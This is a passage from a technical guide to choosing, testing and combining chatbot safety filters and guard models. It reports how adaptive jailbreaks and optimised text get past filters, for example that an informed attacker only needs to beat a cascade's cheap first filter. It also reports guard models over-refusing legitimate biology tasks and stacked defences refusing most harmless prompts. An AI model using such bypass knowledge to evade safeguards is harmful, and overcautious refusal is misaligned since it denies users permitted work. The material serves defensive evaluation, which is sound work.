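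Researchers can also blame leaked test data for a failure that has another cause. In *GuardNet* (2026), a ProtectAI detector got a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and zero on JailbreakBench. The researchers concluded that it had memorised the first benchmark. But when Fomin tested a ProtectAI detector, it caught 74% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests. JailbreakBench's harmful prompts are plain requests, so the detector in *GuardNet* probably scored zero because it detects jailbreaks rather than harmful requests.

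### Testing with an informed adversary

None of the tests so far includes an attacker who adapts to the filter. Fomin writes that Nasr and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences and argued that fixed tests overstate how robust such defences are.

For this test, the developer gives a skilled tester the policy, a description of the filter and a fixed number of attempts per request. The tester should know whether an attacker would see the filter's score or only its verdict. A request counts as broken if any attempt passes the filter and gets a harmful answer. It helps to record results after one, ten and 100 attempts, because a filter that withstands 100 attempts is much more useful than one that fails on the second, even if both eventually fail. The successful prompts belong in a restricted file, not in the published report. The developer can add them to later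 tests, but they become a fixed test like any other.

An attack that adapts can succeed far more often than a fixed set of prompts. In tests by Wang and colleagues, 0.4% of jailbreaks from the internet got past WildGuard and drew a harmful answer from the model. X-Teaming, an automated attack in which language models plan a conversation and revise it as they go, succeeded on 96% of requests with the same filter in place, and on at least 91% with 11 of the 13 filter setups. Part of the difference comes from spreading the attack over several messages, so these figures don't isolate the effect of adapting to the filter.

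### Tests that make a filter look better than it is

A developer who sets the threshold and measures recall on the same attacks will get a higher figure than new attacks would give, as with NVIDIA's default perplexity threshold. Even a partial overlap between the data used to set the threshold and the data used to test it can limit how far a result generalizes. Wang and colleagues set a threshold at the highest perplexity among JailbreakBench's harmful prompts, then built several of their attacks from requests in the same benchmark. The filter caught 38% of the attacks with machine-made suffixes. Requests from another source could change both the threshold and the attacks' perplexity, so the filter may catch a different share.

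Another mistake is to use one general-purpose tool to check the test data for another. ParaGuard, a dataset that Anonto and colleagues built to study inconsistent refusals, shows the risk. They took 2,000 prompts from three public benchmarks and generated five rewordings of each. They kept a rewording if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original's and no more than 90% of its characters overlapped with the original. It also needed a safety score between 0.30 and 0.70, which they computed from a toxicity classifier, a hate-speech classifier and a general text classifier. They don't describe a human check. Assuming all the original prompts stayed in the dataset, these rules removed only about 13% of the rewordings.

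A similarity of 0.60 is weak evidence that two prompts mean the same thing, because adding "not" to a sentence can leave its similarity to the original at 0.98. A polite request for something dangerous might get a middling safety score. If a rewording turned a harmless request into a harmful one, a model would be right to refuse it, but the study would count the refusal as an inconsistency.

ParaGuard would be even less suitable for testing an embedding filter. The similarity rule has already removed the rewordings whose embeddings moved furthest, the ones most likely to change that filter's output. A toxicity filter would have a similar advantage, because the safety rule removes prompts with extreme scores. With a high threshold, such a filter might flag almost nothing and seem to have hardly any false alarms. Developers who cleaned training data with Perspective and then used Perspective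 to evaluate the model made much the same mistake.

Embeddings are still useful for finding obvious copies. *StepGuard* (2026) compared each test instruction for a guard model with the most similar one in its training data, and the similarity was below 0.90 for at least 99.7% of test instructions. This is good evidence against near-copies, but two prompts from the same family can score below 0.90 if the rest of their text differs, so a person should also read a random sample of pairs. If none of 300 randomly chosen rewordings changes the meaning of its original, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the whole set do.

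### A sample test report

All the numbers in this report are invented. The filter compares prompts sent to a travel company's chatbot with a list of 8,000 known jailbreaks. The company tolerates a false-positive rate of 0.2%, and the threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.81.

| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | 20,000 prompts, 1–14 September | 40 false alarms (0.20%, by design) |
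| Checking the threshold | 20,000 new prompts, 15–28 September | 46 false alarms (0.23%; plausible range 0.17–0.31%) |
| English prompts in that check | 17,600 | 27 false alarms (0.15%) |
| Spanish prompts in that check | 2,400 | 19 false alarms (0.79%) |
| Jailbreaks, random split | 400 | 92% caught |
| Jailbreaks, whole families held out | 300 from 12 families | 57% caught; 8% to 96% by family |
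| Jailbreaks that appeared after the list closed | 150 | 60% caught |
| Rewordings of jailbreaks the filter catches | 100 jailbreaks, 5 human-checked rewordings each | 71 of 500 rewordings passed; at least one passed for 34 of 100 jailbreaks |
| Rewordings of harmless prompts | 100 prompts, 5 human-checked rewordings each | 3 of 500 rewordings flagged |
| The same jailbreaks in two languages | 200 | 88% caught in English, 61% in Spanish |
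| Informed tester, up to 20 attempts | 50 requests | 41 passed the filter; 9 of these also got a harmful answer |

The filter should block flagged prompts in English, with the output filter still running behind it. In Spanish, its false-positive rate is about four times the limit, so it should send flagged prompts to a second filter instead of blocking them. A stricter Spanish threshold would reduce false positives, but recall would fall below 61%. Recall on new kinds of jailbreak should be reported as 57%, not 92%. All the tests should be repeated if the embedding model changes.

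## When a purpose-built filter does better

The travel company whose embedding filter caught only 57% of unfamiliar jailbreaks could instead train its own filter on examples labelled under its own policy. That takes more work than using a general-purpose tool, and the resulting filter isn't always better.

### From a policy to training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic built such a filter. They began with a "constitution", a written policy that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list included purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list included explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted list matters as much as the forbidden one because it supplies harmless examples that share a subject with the harmful ones. Without them, a filter could do well in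 training by flagging everything that mentions chemicals.

A language model without safety training then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Because each example started from a category, nobody had to read it to label it. The researchers translated and reworded the examples and put some into the form of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and they added a large pool of ordinary harmless queries to reduce false alarms. When the policy changes, they can edit the constitution and regenerate the examples.

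### From examples to a score

Most guard models start as ordinary language models. Developers fine-tune them, which means training them further on the labelled examples, until they answer each text with a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". The probabilities of the two words give a score:

**s = p(unsafe) / (p(unsafe) + p(safe))**

A developer can set a threshold on this score, but many instead use the verdict itself, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5 without tuning it for the product's traffic.

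A filter on outputs would normally have to wait for the complete answer. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by training theirs to predict, after every token, whether the full answer would turn out to be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as one prediction passes the threshold. Since it can't take that decision back, the score that counts is the highest so far:

**s(t) = max p(harmful | first i tokens), over all i up to t**

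Training directly on this maximum was unstable because only the highest-scoring token in each answer provided a training signal. The researchers therefore began by training on every token's prediction and shifted gradually to the maximum. As with a windowed perplexity filter, a long harmless answer has more chances than a short one to cross the threshold.

An activation classifier, or probe, needs no second language model. When a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

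**s = σ(w · h + b)**

Here h is the list of activations, σ is the conversion function, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. With 4,000 activations, the score takes about 4,000 multiplications per token, compared with roughly eight billion for a guard model with eight billion parameters. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) calls such filters "intrinsic guards" and uses them to score an answer while the model is still writing it. These filters work only if the developer can read the protected model's activations, which rules out most models that run on another company's servers. An update to the model can also make the threshold wrong, as Shire and Kim found.

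### What the first Constitutional Classifiers achieved

Anthropic's prototype filter was hard to break but too strict to use. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, and a filter that strict would stop many attacks simply because it refuses so much.

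The researchers then trained a second version on a smaller model, with a much longer list of permitted content and a policy restricted to chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of their synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

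The researchers chose the thresholds partly on their own jailbreak data, which can make a result look better than it is. The effect is probably small here, because limits on false positives left them free to choose only the balance between the input and output thresholds. The breadth of the policy made more difference. When they applied the same improved method to the prototype's broader policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, so a developer who wants to cover ten subjects shouldn't expect a rate of 0.38%.

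They also tried a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a filter without training it, giving it written instructions and, in one version, 32 examples from the training data. The trained filters blocked more jailbreaks, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less to run than any of these versions. This is good evidence that the training itself helped.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the second version. None of the 339 participants got past the filters on all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not change the filters during the test, though in a real product it could have retrained them on the attacks it saw. Cunningham and colleagues later built a two-stage version that needs less computation.

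### Guard models that anyone can download

A developer without Anthropic's resources will probably start with a guard model that somebody else has trained. These are the best known:

| Guard model | Maker | Built from | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | Llama 4 | 14 fixed categories |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Gemma 2 | Four types of harm, with a written guideline |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | Qwen3 | Ten categories; verdicts of safe, controversial or unsafe |
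| Nemotron Safety Guard | NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 | 23 categories |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | gpt-oss | The developer's own policy, supplied with each request |

Unlike most of the other filters, gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy each time and reasons about whether the text breaks it, so a developer can change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests it on several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if every verdict is right. The 120b and 20b models scored 46.3% and 43.6%, compared with 32.5% and 32.1% for the general models they were built from. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better, and recommends considering one for more complex risks.

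### Guard models against borrowed tools

The most useful direct comparison comes from Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*. They ran 14 filters on 79,331 texts. Besides guard models, they included a toxicity classifier called EthicalEye, a politeness classifier and a hate-speech classifier. Their published precision and recall imply the false-positive rates below, which are close enough for a fair comparison:

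| Filter | False-positive rate | Toxic web text caught | BeaverTails caught | HarmBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EthicalEye (toxicity) | 36% | 71% | 31% | 7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 31% | 73% | 88% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 33% | 67% | 93% | 100% |

BeaverTails covers harms such as violence and self-harm, and HarmBench consists of harmful requests to a chatbot. The general-purpose tool did about as well as the guard models on toxic web text but was almost useless on harmful requests. This agrees with the ToxicChat experiment, in which the same small model caught far more jailbreaks after training on chatbot prompts than on online comments.

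The hate-speech classifier caught 16% of all harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 10%. Llama Guard 4 caught 33% at a false-positive rate of 11%, and ShieldGemma caught 45% at 12%. A chart in the study implies different false-positive rates for several filters, but the rates given here agree with the study's published accuracy and AUC.

Neither this study nor the broader benchmarks below tested perplexity, embedding or hash filters, but Aegis, an NVIDIA dataset, allows a rough comparison for embeddings. Alanova and colleagues' embedding filter had an F1 of about 6 on it at a 1% false-positive rate, and about 56 at a threshold loose enough to catch half of the harmful requests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists F1 scores of 68 and 71 for Llama Guard 4 on two versions of Aegis, and 81 and 87 for NVIDIA's NemoGuard. The test samples differ, and NemoGuard may have had an advantage because NVIDIA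 also made the dataset. But flagging every request in a test where half are harmful gives an F1 of 67, which is higher than the embedding filter's score even at the looser threshold.

### The guard model that missed 75%

Harsh and colleagues' most striking result is that gpt-oss-safeguard missed 75% of unsafe content. All of the harmless texts in their test data and 73% of the harmful ones are web text from RealToxicityPrompts, and they labeled each of these texts unsafe if any of seven Perspective scores exceeded 0.5. A guard model that allows a swear word because of its context is therefore counted as missing unsafe content.

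That can't explain everything, since gpt-oss-safeguard missed 19% of the requests on HarmBench and 64% on BeaverTails, which people labelled. But BeaverTails' labels apply to a question and its answer together, and the study scored only prompts, so some of the misses there may be harmless questions that received harmful answers.

The choice of threshold accounts for much of the gap between gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard, which came first with 84% recall. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict as unsafe, which gave it a false-positive rate of 46%, or about 458,000 false alarms in the example of one million prompts a day. If "controversial" counts as safe, Qwen3Guard catches 47% at a false-positive rate of about 7%, while gpt-oss-safeguard catches 25% at about the same rate. Qwen3Guard's lead then shrinks from 59 points to 22. Harsh and colleagues rank the filters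 by recall because they consider misses worse than false alarms, but ranking by recall alone favors filters that flag more prompts, whether or not those prompts are unsafe.

### Filters in front of a working chatbot

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested filters on the prompts and outputs of seven chatbots. It first measured errors on 417 plain harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. Llama Guard caught 96% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's general content moderation tool caught 77% and wrongly flagged 5%.

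The researchers then ran ten kinds of jailbreak and found that at least one filter could detect nearly all of them. However, Meta's Prompt Guard, one of the most successful detectors, also flagged every harmless request, which makes this result less reassuring. The results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a filter without special training, are better evidence. The model usually let through less than 5% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 14% of the paired harmless requests.

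Llama Guard's results depended on the attack. One attack program succeeded on 98% of requests to an unfiltered Mistral 7B chatbot, but only 8% of its prompts got past Llama Guard at both stages, compared with 20% for another program. Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which attacked models without filters, probably overstated the danger. That conclusion is fair for attacks that ignore the filter, but most of these attacks were not designed to evade one.

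In *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested attacks aimed at purpose-built filters. They took examples that five leading guard models all flagged correctly and added text that a program had optimised to change the verdict. On average across domains, the larger Granite Guardian then let through 93% of them, and WildGuard let through 20%. A purpose-built filter can therefore be about as fragile as a general-purpose tool, and its accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't show how well it withstands attacks.

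### Outside the training policy

*GUARDSET-X* tested 19 filters in eight domains, including finance, law and education. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 real policies, extracted over 1,000 rules, and had language models write examples that broke each rule. They then had those examples rewritten into harmless ones on the same topic. In finance, the smaller Granite Guardian had the highest recall, at 86%. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, OpenAI's older text moderation tool and the smallest ShieldGemma caught nothing, probably because they had no category for financial crime. Newer versions of a guard model weren't always better. Llama Guard 4 scored lower than Llama Guard 3 on hate speech, though it scored higher on average across the risks in Instagram's policy.

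*Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) reports that four guard models raised fewer false alarms on average than six general language models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma covers only four types of harm, and it missed most of the harms in BeaverTails, which go well beyond those four. *TRACE* (2026) notes that developers have mostly built guard models for prompts and final answers, and that how well they work on a model's written reasoning is largely unknown. Even on harms their policy covers, guard models often classify a text differently after someone rewords it.

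Their false-positive rates vary just as much. In the *SingProbe* tests, Llama Guard 3 flagged an average of 0.06% of harmless prompts, such as maths problems and programming tasks. In *Exstill* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen3Guard models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of harmless prompts from public benchmarks. The company behind that test was promoting its own guard model, but the high rates may also reflect the prompts, since those in safety benchmarks are often meant to look risky. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested filters on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. Granite Guardian's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three, while ShieldGemma flagged none. So purpose-built filters can still react to single words, much as toxicity classifiers do.

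Filter rankings change with the data. Harsh and colleagues' test placed gpt-oss-safeguard second to last, but in *Yuvion LLM* (2026) it won 64% of pairwise comparisons across 51 datasets, ahead of Qwen3Guard. General-purpose models can also compete with purpose-built filters. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which covers several kinds of media, two of the top three filters had no special training for safety filtering.

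Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) compares guard models on the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. The testing company produced it with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models, but says it did the analysis independently. It also published the instructions it used. The headline score is an average F1 in which 450 specially written prompts count as much as 5,083 from ToxicChat. For gpt-oss-safeguard and other models that accept a policy, the company wrote one broad policy and used it on all three datasets. People had labelled each dataset under different definitions, so a model could lose points by following its instructions correctly. The company concludes that no guard model is best for every product, which seems right.

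### Cost and delay

Xin and colleagues measured how long each filter took to check the prompts and outputs in a conversation. Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds on their hardware, OpenAI's moderation tool took 0.46 seconds over the internet, and o3 took about 7 seconds. (The study's text gives these figures in milliseconds, but its table gives seconds, which must be right because no hosted reasoning model answers in seven milliseconds.) Each o3 check cost just under one cent, so a million checks a day would cost $9,600 daily.

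A small guard model is fast enough for most chat products if the developer has a graphics processor to run it. Artificial Analysis points out that a prompt filter can run while the main model starts its answer, which hides the delay.

### What decides the choice

The rule for setting a threshold extends to choosing between two filters. Let R be a filter's recall, q its false-positive rate and C its running cost per prompt, including the harm done by delay. As before, p is the base rate, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The purpose-built filter (B) beats the borrowed tool (A) when:

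**M × p × (R_B − R_A) > F × (1 − p) × (q_B − q_A) + (C_B − C_A)**

The figures for Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation tool can serve as an example, with OpenAI's tool as A. In the million-prompt example, Llama Guard would catch 950 more harmful prompts a day than OpenAI's tool and raise 9,950 more false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, catching those prompts makes up for 19,000 false alarms. Llama Guard is therefore the better choice as long as its extra running cost is less bad than about 9,000 false alarms a day.

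A developer can often guess the result without these numbers. For a list of known items, a matching tool already has high recall and very few false alarms, so a trained filter adds little. But no list can fully cover an open category such as advice on fraud.

It also matters whether two nearly identical texts can deserve different verdicts because of what the person wants. To test a borrowed tool on this, the developer can take 50 pairs of similar requests from the policy, each with one harmful and one harmless request, and count how often the tool scores the harmful one higher. If it does so in about half of the pairs, it does no better than chance on the cases the policy is supposed to settle.

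Attackers who adapt will reduce the recall of either kind of filter, so the choice between them depends on how well the developer can repair each one. A developer can train a purpose-built filter on variations of a new attack. With a general-purpose tool, the usual options are to add entries to a list or lower the threshold, and both tend to cause more false alarms.

Building a filter also requires labelled data. A language model can write many of the examples, but somebody has to check a sample and keep some for testing. A developer with a clear policy and no examples can start with a model like gpt-oss-safeguard, then use the cases people have reviewed to train a faster filter.

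Delay matters when the only sufficiently accurate filter is a large reasoning model and users expect an immediate reply. It is rarely a reason to choose between a hash and a small guard model, since both are fast.

### Re-uploaded images

Suppose moderators at a photo-sharing service have removed 20,000 images, and users keep uploading the same ones. A perceptual hash is the right tool here. The moderators have already judged each image, so the filter only has to recognise copies of it. One copy of each image is enough to build the list of hashes, and computing a hash takes very little time. A classifier would have to assess every copy separately, and its results would sometimes differ from the moderators' decisions.

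The hash filter's recall on all prohibited images depends on how many of them are copies. If c is the share that are copies of listed images, and m is the share of copies that still match after resizing and editing, then:

**recall = c × m**

If 95% of harmful uploads are copies of known images and the hash filter matches 90% of those copies, its recall is about 86%. If only 10% are copies, recall falls to 9%, and even a perfect hash would catch only 10%. The service can estimate this share by having moderators check a random sample of uploads. If the share is low or falling, the service needs a classifier for new images as well as the hash filter.

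### A bank's chatbot

A bank whose chatbot answers questions about accounts, cards and transfers may want to block requests for help with fraud or money laundering. Such requests can be polite and fluent, so toxicity and perplexity scores are of little use. An embedding filter or a topic gate would also struggle, because a customer asking why a large cash deposit triggers a report sounds much like a criminal trying to avoid one.

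Suppose the chatbot receives 20,000 messages a day, of which 20 are harmful. The table applies Kang and colleagues' results for finance, with false-positive rates worked out from recall and F1 on the assumption that half of their examples were harmless:

| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | Caught a day | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86% | 4.3% | 17 | 850 |
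| WildGuard | 77% | 1.2% | 15 | 230 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 76% | 0.4% | 15 | 80 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 47% | 12 | 9,300 |
| Azure Content Safety | 0% | unknown | 0 | unknown |

The real false-alarm counts should be lower, because the harmless examples in the test were chosen to resemble harmful ones, while most customers ask routine questions, such as what their balance is. At the test's rates, Granite Guardian catches about two more harmful messages a day than GPT-4o and raises about 770 more false alarms, so it is worth choosing only if missing one harmful message is as bad as raising several hundred false alarms.

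If the bank expects people to attack the filter itself, WildGuard looks better. When Kang and colleagues added optimised text to the finance examples, WildGuard missed 4% of those it had previously caught, and GPT-4o missed 33%. They didn't run this test on the smaller Granite Guardian, but the larger version missed 84%.

The bank should start by testing both WildGuard and a general model on its own messages. Its fraud team can already tell suspicious requests from ones that only sound suspicious, so it could label a few thousand messages and train a filter on them. Customers will hardly notice an extra tenth of a second, so delay isn't a serious obstacle.

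### Dangerous technical requests

For a general chatbot that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, every condition except cost favors a purpose-built filter on both prompts and outputs. The category of harmful content is open-ended, students and researchers ask similar questions for good reasons, and attackers will keep trying.

The added refusals are easier to accept when the harm is this great. Anthropic's filters added refusals for 0.38% of prompts. At that rate, a service handling a million prompts a day would refuse 3,800 more of them. In Anthropic's tests, the filters stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. If one such attack a day would succeed without the filters, the added refusals are justified when a miss is at least 4,000 times as bad as a false alarm, before counting the extra computing. Help with a mass-casualty weapon easily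 meets that threshold, but help with picking a lock falls far short of it.

A downloaded guard model is a poor substitute for a purpose-built filter. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested several guard models on 40 legitimate biology tasks. Llama Guard 4 refused 22, Qwen3Guard 14, and WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard 11 each. The rates are uncertain with only 40 tasks, but even 11 refusals would make a research assistant very annoying to use. Supplying a policy didn't solve the problem. LatchBio gave Shieldstral, which accepts a question as its policy, a question specifically about biosecurity risks, and it still did worse than other guard models.

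The company therefore has to write a detailed policy with specialists in the field and include many examples of legitimate laboratory work in the training data. If it runs its own model, it can add a probe, which takes very little computing. If it builds on another company's model, it should first find out what the provider already blocks, because a second filter on the same subject may add more false alarms than protection.

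## Combining filters and keeping them accurate

How a developer connects two filters affects whether the second adds more protection than false alarms. The system can block a prompt when either filter flags it, or only when the second filter confirms the first one's flag.

### Letting any filter block

If four filters each have a 1% false-positive rate and make independent errors, all four pass 0.99⁴ of harmless prompts, or 96.1%, so together they wrongly block 3.9%. In the example of one million prompts a day, 5,000 of them harmful, that means about 39,200 false alarms a day, compared with 9,950 for one filter.

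In return, the system misses a harmful prompt only if every filter misses it. If two filters have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

**P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))**

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) use this formula in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* to examine the common advice to stack several defences. Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of harmful prompts. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 1%, or 50 prompts a day. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%, or 275 a day. That is fewer than the 500 that one filter would miss alone, but 5.5 times as many as multiplying the two miss rates suggests.

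False alarms can cancel out this benefit. If any one of the six filters that Xin and colleagues compared could block a request, Prompt Guard alone would stop all traffic. The other five together would wrongly block about 36% of the harmless requests in that test if their errors were independent, and at least 14% even if their false alarms overlapped completely.

A majority vote doesn't remove shared errors either. In a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

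### Checking only what a cheap filter flags

Suppose the cheap filter in a cascade has 98% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, the accurate one behind it has 95% and 1%, and their errors are independent:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Escalated by the cheap filter | 4,900 | 99,500 |
| Blocked by the accurate filter | 4,655 | 995 |

The accurate filter examines 104,400 prompts. The cascade catches 93% of harmful prompts, and 82% of the prompts it blocks are harmful. If the accurate filter examined all traffic by itself, it would catch 95 more harmful prompts but raise 8,955 more false alarms. The cascade also cuts the accurate filter's workload by about 90%. At the price Xin and colleagues paid for checks by OpenAI's o3, the daily bill would fall from $9,600 to about $1,000, although one user in ten would still wait several seconds.

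The estimate of 995 false alarms is probably too low, because different filters often flag the same harmless prompts. The formula above also works for false alarms. With false-positive rates of 10% and 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the number from 995 to about 3,970. In the worst case, the first filter escalates every harmless prompt that the accurate filter wrongly flags. All 9,950 false alarms then remain, and only 32% of blocks are correct. The developer should therefore measure the accurate filter's false-positive rate on harmless prompts that the first filter has flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

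Shared misses lower recall less in a cascade. If the accurate filter has 95% recall overall and would also have missed the 100 harmful prompts that the first filter missed, total recall is 95% instead of 93%.

### Which prompts may skip the accurate filter

A cascade cannot catch more than its first filter escalates. With its 2.7% recall on ToxicChat, Perspective would escalate only 135 of the 5,000 harmful prompts in the example, so even a perfect second filter would miss the other 4,865. Perplexity would be just as bad as a first filter. Wang and colleagues found that a perplexity filter caught up to 96% of machine-made suffixes, depending on the target model, but none of the prompts from eight other kinds of attack.

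A tool with low recall can still send extra prompts to the accurate filter, as long as it never exempts prompts from that filter. Suppose the developer adds an embedding filter with a 1% false-positive rate to the example, and it catches 40 of the 100 harmful prompts that the cheap filter misses. If the filters' errors are independent, the accurate filter would examine about 9,000 more prompts, catch 38 more harmful ones and raise 90 more false alarms. Adding the embedding filter is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms.

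Attackers also need to get past only the lightweight first filter, because the accurate second filter doesn't check what the first one lets through. An informed tester should therefore attack the first filter separately as well as the whole system.

### What happened when researchers stacked seven defences

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven defences on Vicuna-7B, a chatbot from 2023. The stack included a perplexity filter, a guard model and two probes. Two other defences changed the chatbot's input instead of filtering it. One added instructions that encouraged refusal, and the other made altered copies of the prompt and took a vote among the chatbot's answers to them.

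An attack program that wrote fluent prompts succeeded on 74% of requests with no defence, 3% with the guard model alone and 2% with all seven defences. The difference between 3% and 2% is too small to show that the other six helped. But on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, the chatbot's refusal rate was 8% with no defence, 26% with the guard model alone and 83% with all seven.

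The researchers also attacked four pairs of defences, none of which included the guard model. No pair did better than its stronger member alone. Combining six defences, again without the guard model, helped a little. 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 65% against the best of the six alone, but the success rate predicted from their separate results was 47%.

Testing the defences separately also underestimated how many harmless prompts the full stack would refuse. The individual defences refused 60 between them, but the full stack refused another 23 that none of them had refused alone, probably because two of the defences changed what the chatbot and the later filters received. The arithmetic for combining filters works only if every filter examines the same text and does nothing except pass or flag it. Otherwise, the developer has to test the full stack.

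How well the guard model worked depended on the attack. A different attack program, which used a language model to rewrite its requests, got past the guard model and drew harmful answers on 19% of attempts, with about a thirtieth of the search effort. A developer who chose filters by testing them against only the first program would have relied too heavily on the guard model.

### Anthropic's cascade

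Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is a well-documented example of a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate prompt and output filters with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the prompt. An answer in coded language may look harmless without the prompt that set up the code. In tests with human attackers, the exchange classifier more than halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, but it needed 50% more computation.

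Putting a smaller language model in front of the accurate filter reduced the compute needed. The smaller model used about a third as much compute per exchange and escalated about 10% of traffic, but it had to read everything, so it still accounted for about 77% of the total. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. A more efficient accurate filter would have cut compute threefold by itself, so the cascade design contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

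The final version saves more by using a probe on the protected chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the cheap filter. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from a smaller Claude model, Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

The probe's score therefore still counts after escalation. This version needs about eight times less computation than the earlier cascade and 40 times less than the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the new cascade would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the larger Claude Opus 4.0.

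Combining the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's helps because the two filters make different errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, their scores agreed less than those of two ordinary classifiers did. Together, they stopped more attacks than either did alone. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason to have it escalate exchanges instead of refusing them.

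The researchers ran the final system in a shadow deployment throughout December 2025, scoring live requests without acting on them. It would have refused 0.05% of them, or fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges that the probe escalated. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from its first system's 0.38%. But the paper also gives a live refusal rate of 0.073% for its own version of the older design, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. The earlier cascade had a lower refusal rate than the final system, at 0.036%. These rates include correct refusals, so they are not false-positive rates.

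Human attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The earlier cascade had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, attackers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time, so this is weak evidence that the final system is harder to break. The evidence for the large saving in computation is much stronger.

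### Roles for borrowed tools

Each borrowed tool can do a limited job in a cascade:

| Tool | Suitable role | Response to a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Recognising known items | Block the item, and have a person check it before anyone reports the user |
| Perplexity | Catching unreadable suffixes | Send the prompt to a more accurate filter |
| Embedding similarity | Routing by topic and recognising copied jailbreaks | Send the prompt to the filter for that topic |
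| Toxicity classifier | Ordering a queue of reported abuse | Show the item to reviewers sooner |

Embeddings suit routing because they capture a text's subject better than its purpose. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where a fast classifier checks only whether content concerns biology and a filter that uses more compute then assesses the danger. An embedding filter could replace the fast classifier if tests showed very high recall for the topic, including in other languages and in long prompts.

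A toxicity score is useful for ordering a queue only when the queue is for abusive language. Sorting possible weapons requests by toxicity would put the polite ones last, even if they were dangerous.

### Pinning versions and rescoring a fixed sample

Pinning a version means keeping the system on one exact model until the developer changes it. The developer should also record the filter's instructions, its threshold and the code that prepares text for it. For a probe, the record has to include the version of the chatbot whose activations the probe reads.

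A stored text that gets a new score when no recorded version has changed is an early sign of trouble. However, filters made from language models vary a little even when nothing is wrong. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeatedly asked the same pinned model to judge the same answers, its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of pairs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. The developer therefore needs to measure this normal variation before treating a changed verdict as a fault.

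After every change, the developer should rescore a fixed sample of harmful and harmless items and compare the verdicts one by one. Comparing only totals can miss a problem, because 30 new false alarms and 30 corrected ones leave the false-positive rate unchanged. If most changed verdicts go in the same direction or affect the same language, that is a bad sign. A supplier may retrain a model without notice, as Jigsaw did with Perspective, so the developer should also rescore the sample on a schedule.

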